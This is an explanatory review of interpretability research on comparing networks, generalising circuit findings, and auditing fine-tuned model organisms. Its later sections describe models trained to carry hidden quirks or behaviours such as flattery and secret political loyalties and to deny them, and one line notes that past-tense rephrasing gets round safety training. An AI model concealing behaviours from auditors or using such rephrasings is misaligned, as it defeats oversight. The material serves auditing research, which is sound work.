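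A difference in neuron order can create a barrier between networks that compute the same function. For example, the network from the theory section, y = 4·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂), computes the same function as a copy with its two neurons swapped. Halfway between the two networks' weights, both neurons compute ReLU(x₁) and both outgoing weights are 2.5, so y = 5·ReLU(x₁). The output no longer depends on x₂, and on the input (3, 1) it is 15 instead of 12.

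*Permutation alignment* is meant to remove such barriers by reordering one network's neurons, layer by layer, to match the other's before averaging the weights. One method matches the neurons by their activations. In the example, this would undo the swap and make every network on the line identical. Entezari and colleagues proposed in 2021 that reordering is enough to remove the barrier between any two networks that ordinary training produces. Later experiments supported this in many settings, though not in Kwok and colleagues' study.

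Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, asked whether the remaining barriers reveal different mechanisms. They define mechanisms by what a network responds to. A network is invariant to a change in the input, such as a new background, if making that change at random doesn't increase its loss. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same changes from a list chosen in advance.

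This definition does not cover internal parts. The Clock and Pizza networks both add every pair of numbers correctly, so changing the inputs would probably not distinguish them by this standard, however differently they work inside. The definition also depends on the list of changes, which may omit the one that would distinguish two networks.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two networks both have low loss on the same dataset, but no straight low-loss path connects them even after allowing for symmetries such as neuron order, then the networks are mechanistically dissimilar. They prove this only for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data, and support it in other settings with experiments. The conjecture is difficult to apply because if the loss still rises along the path after alignment, the alignment algorithm may just have missed a better ordering.

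### Spurious cues

Researchers added a small box to CIFAR-10 images and placed it so that its location indicated the class. Networks trained with the box relied on it, while networks trained without it ignored it. No straight low-loss path in weight space connected the two types of network, even after permutation alignment, but simple curved paths did.

They then fine-tuned box-reliant networks on pictures without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the result usually stayed linearly connected to the original network and still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the reliance went away. This fits the conjecture, and it led them to a fine-tuning method that deliberately creates a barrier. The table gives accuracies for ResNet-18 after fine-tuning on 2,500 clean pictures, where 60% of the original training pictures had boxes:

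| Fine-tuning | No box | Correct box | Box in a random place | Correct box, random picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Barrier method | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

All three networks perform about equally well on clean pictures. But after ordinary fine-tuning, the network still bases its answer on the box when one is present, even if the rest of the picture shows something else. So good performance on clean data doesn't show that fine-tuning has removed a shortcut.

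The barrier method's success is weaker evidence for the conjecture than it looks, because its training objective also pulls together the average representations of pictures with and without boxes. This directly trains the network to ignore the boxes. Lubana and colleagues found that the method needed both this part and the barrier part to work well.

The converse of the conjecture is false, because two networks can be linearly connected and still rely on different information. Suppose x₁ describes an object's shape, x₂ describes its background, and in the training data both always equal the correct output. One linear model computes y = x₁ and another computes y = x₂. Every model on the line between them computes (1 − t)x₁ + t·x₂, which is also correct on the training data, so there is no barrier. But on an object with shape 3 and background 5, the first model outputs 3, the second outputs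 5, and the one halfway between them outputs 4.

Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this exception but consider it mainly theoretical, because they expect it to occur only when two mechanisms are similarly complex. Even so, an auditor who finds no barrier between a base model and its fine-tuned version can't conclude that both rely on the same information. The auditor would still have to change the shape and the background separately and see how each model responds.

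## From one pair of networks to a general claim

Copying the outputs of Goat's Value Fetcher heads into Llama-7B raised Llama's accuracy to Goat's level. A researcher could report that result as a claim of any of three strengths:

- *These networks*: in this pair, the Value Fetchers can carry the gain from fine-tuning.
- *This recipe*: fine-tuning Llama-7B on Goat's data generally produces a gain that these heads can carry.
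- *A class of recipes*: fine-tuning language models on arithmetic generally improves object tracking through heads of this kind.

The transplant supports a claim only about these two networks. A claim about the training recipe needs new runs with other seeds, and a claim about a class of recipes needs runs with other recipes, because twenty seeds of one recipe are still a single case. Prakash and colleagues did get the same result in a second model, FLoat, which gives some support for a broader claim, but both models came from the same base model.

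### What counts as the same mechanism

Attention heads can swap places within a layer just as neurons can, so a head's number doesn't identify it across runs. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five axes along which parts of two networks might correspond:

| Axis | What would match | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the part does | Every network has a head that attends to the previous token |
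| Positional | Its layer, or its relative depth | The head is about halfway through the network |
| Developmental | When it appears in training | The head appears after about 2 billion tokens |
| Relational | Which parts it works with | The head comes just after heads of another kind |
| Configurational | Its region of weight space or activation space | The head's weights always lie in the same region |

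Trott treats a functional match as the minimum for claiming that two networks share a mechanism. The other matches are optional, but each makes the claim more plausible. Induction heads, for example, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. They match well across models on four of the axes, since they appear in models of many sizes, at similar points in training, at similar relative depths, and together with heads that attend to the previous token.

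Trott tested two of the axes, timing and position, on these previous-token heads. For a sentence of n tokens, a head's score is the average share of its attention that goes from each token to the one before it:

score = Σ A(i, i − 1) / (n − 1), summing over i from 2 to n,

where A(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j. Trott computed this for nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. A single curve that depended only on the training step explained 95% of the variance in the best head's score across all 36 networks. The learning curves of two networks had an average correlation of 0.99 if the networks were the same size and 0.95 if they weren't. Any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high will correlate strongly, so the onset is more informative. It came at roughly 500 to 2,000 steps in runs of 143,000.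 Larger networks developed the heads slightly earlier and faster, and their best heads had higher scores.

The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed, and their relative depth varied a good deal between model sizes.

Trott deliberately chose previous-token heads as an easy case. Information about the previous token is so useful for predicting the next one that training should favor these heads in almost any language model. All 36 networks were also trained on the same text, so the heads could form at a different time with other data. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not ablate them to test whether the networks' predictions depend on them.

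One objection is that automated searches will make such generalisations unnecessary, because researchers can analyse each new network individually. Trott replies that researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how the results resemble each other. They would also need more reliable searches, since current ones can return quite different circuits for the same network.

### Word-sense heads

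"Lamb" means something different in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) examines which attention heads help Pythia models tell such meanings apart. For pairs of sentences sharing an ambiguous word, the researchers measured the distance between a model's two representations of that word and tested how well it predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were. The distances explained 15% of the variance in the ratings for the 14-million-parameter model and 52% for the 410-million-parameter model.

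In the small model, two heads in layer 3 attended strongly from "lamb" to "marinated". Disabling them reduced the explained variance by about 3 percentage points more than disabling other heads in the layer did, a large difference given that the explained variance was 15% before any heads were disabled. But neither head identified word senses in general. When the researchers inserted "sort of" before "lamb", one attended to "of" instead of the adjective, and neither worked reliably when the clue was a verb.

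The larger model had heads that worked despite both changes. Disabling six of them lowered performance by only about 0.1 points more than disabling control heads, averaged over layers, and made no detectable difference in the model's best layer. Rivière and Trott suggest that other heads can take over, as the larger model has 16 times as many heads as the smaller one. A claim that a few heads are responsible for word senses would therefore hold at only one of the two sizes, even though the models share their training data and general design.

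The researchers then looked for the most attentive head in nine seeds of the small model. Attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in all of them, but the head was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. Two equivalent recipes, each run once, would therefore put the head in different layers about half the time, and a rerun band would show that the difference was due to chance. On location, the nine runs support only the claim that the recipe puts the head in layer 3 or 4. They also don't show whether the layer-4 heads matter causally, because the ablations covered only the main release of each model.

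### Explaining why a mechanism develops

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that if different parts do the same job in each run, naming the parts is the wrong level of description. They cite the word-sense heads in support. They also point out that averaging over seeds treats seed-specific details as noise, and they want researchers to make that choice deliberately. Those details aren't noise to an auditor of one released model, and a theory of the training recipe still has to explain why there are two possible layers.

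More broadly, they argue that researchers should study training itself, because an explanation of how training produces a mechanism could apply to networks nobody has examined yet. They cite work by Angelica Chen and others, who noticed that language models develop an internal representation of syntax quite suddenly. By changing when this happened, Chen's team confirmed that the representation brought on a later jump in grammatical ability. Studying training can also show that a conspicuous feature is unimportant. For example, researchers found that neurons in image classifiers that respond to a single class harmed performance and were left over from early training. These neurons had earlier seemed like a good way to understand the classifiers.

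Some safety researchers object that developers have to reduce harm now and can't wait for a theory. Biderman and colleagues accept the need for quick fixes but note that these can be brittle. For example, rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense can get around safety training.

A list of networks that share a mechanism isn't enough to predict which differences in a new training recipe would remove it. A causal account of training might be, but so far much of the evidence comes from small models with public checkpoints. Knowing that an attention head regularly appears around step 1,000 doesn't explain why it forms, or let us predict what would happen with half the data or another optimiser.

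### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Many studies of fine-tuning use model organisms, which usually get their unusual behaviour from training on a narrow set of texts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (October 2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such training leaves a signal that is present even when the model reads something unrelated. Their method is simple:

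1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text, and record the middle layer's activations at the first five tokens.
2. At each position, subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average over the samples.
3. Translate the average difference into words, for example by inserting it into a prompt and recording which tokens the model then predicts.
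4. Steer the fine-tuned model with the difference while it answers unrelated questions.

They tried this on 33 model organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. One organism had learned to give risky financial advice. When they added the difference to its activations and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

To avoid relying on their own reading of such results, the researchers gave them to a GPT-5 agent, which had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. Another model graded the agent's answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the agent had found the broad subject, and higher grades required details.

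| What the investigator had | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues suspect that the signal comes from a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a network can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activation along the difference direction with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models they tried. On ordinary text, predictions improved in two of the three, as expected if the signal is a bias that helps only with the fine-tuning documents. In the third, Gemma, they got slightly worse, but replacing other directions also made them worse.

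Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the signal considerably, even at one ordinary document for every ten narrow ones. With equal amounts of each, the investigator's average grade fell to 2 or below. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, whose signal dropped the most.

Broad chat training left little or no readable trace. A method that works on narrow model organisms may therefore be detecting a signal that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce. Such a signal could have helped Delta-Crosscoder, for example, since all ten of its successes were on the same four kinds of organism.

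### The Model Organism Lottery

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the result depends on the way researchers build the organism. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, they trained 61 organisms from two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each organism had one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions.

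Six of the seven techniques added the quirk after the model's normal training, using DPO, imitation of example answers, or synthetic documents, each with and without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh, integrated DPO, put the quirk into the model's normal preference training, where it made up less than 2.5% of the data. This is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice. There are also 96 distilled variants, made by training student models on the outputs of quirky teachers with the other architecture.

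To separate readability from the strength of the quirk, they adjusted training until the variants of each quirk showed it about equally often on 435 relevant prompts. They then scored each model with four tools, mostly applied to activation differences on unrelated text:

- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to describe activations in words. An investigator model that didn't know the quirk read the descriptions and guessed it, and the score was the share of correct guesses.
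- For steering, an investigator compared answers written with and without the activation difference added, and a grader scored its guess from 1 to 5.
- The logit lens converts the difference directly into probabilities for tokens. A judge that knew the quirk marked the relevant tokens, and the score was their total probability.
- The Jacobian lens is a related method with the same scoring.

For the oracle and the two lenses, they estimated a noise floor by applying the judge for one quirk to models with another.

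The scores varied widely even among models that behaved alike. These are the logit-lens results for the OLMo models with the submarine quirk:

| Training | Shows the quirk | Score, last layer | Score, layer before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.034 | 0.012 |
| Later DPO, mixed data | 77.5% | 0.095 | 0.073 |
| Later DPO, quirk data only | 74.9% | 0.208 | 0.101 |
| Later imitation, mixed data | 76.6% | 0.162 | 0.008 |
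| Later imitation, quirk data only | 75.2% | 0.687 | 0.003 |

In the last layer, the most readable of the five models scores 20 times as high as the least readable, but one layer earlier it has the lowest score. A researcher who tested the logit lens on only one model at one layer could have concluded that it works well or poorly, depending on which model and layer they chose.

The ranking of the techniques often changed from one quirk to another and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. Replacing adapted conversations with entirely synthetic ones generally made the submarine quirk harder to find, although the models showed it about as often. Integrated DPO gave oracles and steering their lowest or second-lowest scores on every quirk. Quirks were harder still to find in distilled students, on average. Oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of attempts on students, compared with 41.1% on directly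 trained models. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a student learns from its teacher's ordinary-sounding answers and so doesn't pick up the odd style of the original quirk data.

Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using oracles on OLMo models, it clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This seems to conflict with what Minder and colleagues found, but they kept the number of narrow documents fixed, so mixing could also weaken the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues instead trained until the behaviour was equally strong. This difference may explain part of the disagreement but probably not all, because in two of Minder and colleagues' three models the signal faded with only a modest loss of the false facts.

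Matching the behaviour also meant using recipes that differed in more than their objective. For the submarine quirk in OLMo, integrated DPO used about 385,000 examples, while later DPO on quirk data alone used 368 examples and a learning rate four times as high. The results are good evidence that the whole recipe matters, but they don't isolate the effect of the objective or show that the networks produce the quirk by different mechanisms. Two networks could mention submarines for the same internal reason even if only one also carries a submarine signal on unrelated text.

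### More seeds or more recipes

Szablewski and colleagues retrained the OLMo cake models with three data orders and found that the scores varied little. They take this as evidence that chance doesn't explain the differences between techniques. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the tools mostly failed on the cake quirk, and scores near zero have little room to vary.

If the pattern does hold more widely, researchers who want a general claim should spend their computation on new recipes before extra seeds. With m recipes drawn at random from a class and k runs of each, the average score has a standard error of

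√(σ_recipe²/m + σ_run²/(mk)),

where σ_recipe is the standard deviation between recipes and σ_run the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe. Suppose these are 20 and 3 points. Twenty-one runs of one recipe give a standard error of 20 points, whereas three runs of each of seven recipes give 7.6. A single run of each of the seven would give almost the same, also about 7.6.

Fine-tuning techniques are hard to draw at random because nobody has a list of all the ways to fine-tune a language model, and Trott notes that it's unclear what a representative sample of models would be. Testing seven techniques that a research team happened to choose can show that a result fails to generalise, but it can't give a reliable estimate of how often the result would hold.

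### The case for artificial pairs

Evidence from much larger models also suggests that results depend on how researchers build the organism. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties. They instilled each behaviour through either synthetic documents or example conversations, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

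An automated investigator found the behaviours more easily in the models trained on documents. With its best tool, which generates many varied openings for the model to continue, it succeeded on over 80% of them. The tool helped much less on models trained on conversations, and hardly at all when those models also had the stronger training against confession. Tools that look inside the network raised success from 40% to 47% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference on the corresponding conversation-trained models. Unlike Szablewski and colleagues, Sheshadri and colleagues didn't match the strength of the behaviour across training methods, which may explain some of the gap.

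Despite these problems, artificial pairs are useful, mainly because researchers know what they trained the model to do. When a method finds nothing in a commercial model, researchers usually can't tell whether it missed something or there was nothing to find. Artificial pairs also let researchers change one part of the training at a time, which is how they discovered these problems.

Failure on an easy model organism is often more informative than success, because a method that can't find a behaviour that leaves a strong trace even on unrelated text is unlikely to find a subtler one. Some real fine-tuning is also narrow, as when a company adapts a model to medicine or law. Minder and colleagues found weaker but partly readable traces in models adapted to a domain, so these traces may be useful evidence for someone auditing such a model.

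Both teams that criticise current organisms suggest improvements. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include several training methods, data sources and architectures, along with distilled models as a hard case that takes few resources to make. They would also match the models on how often they show their behaviours, and report those rates. A sensible further step would be to develop a method on some recipes and test it on others that its developers haven't used. A crosscoder that finds hidden behaviours only in models trained on synthetic documents would then fail before anyone relied on it to audit a real model.
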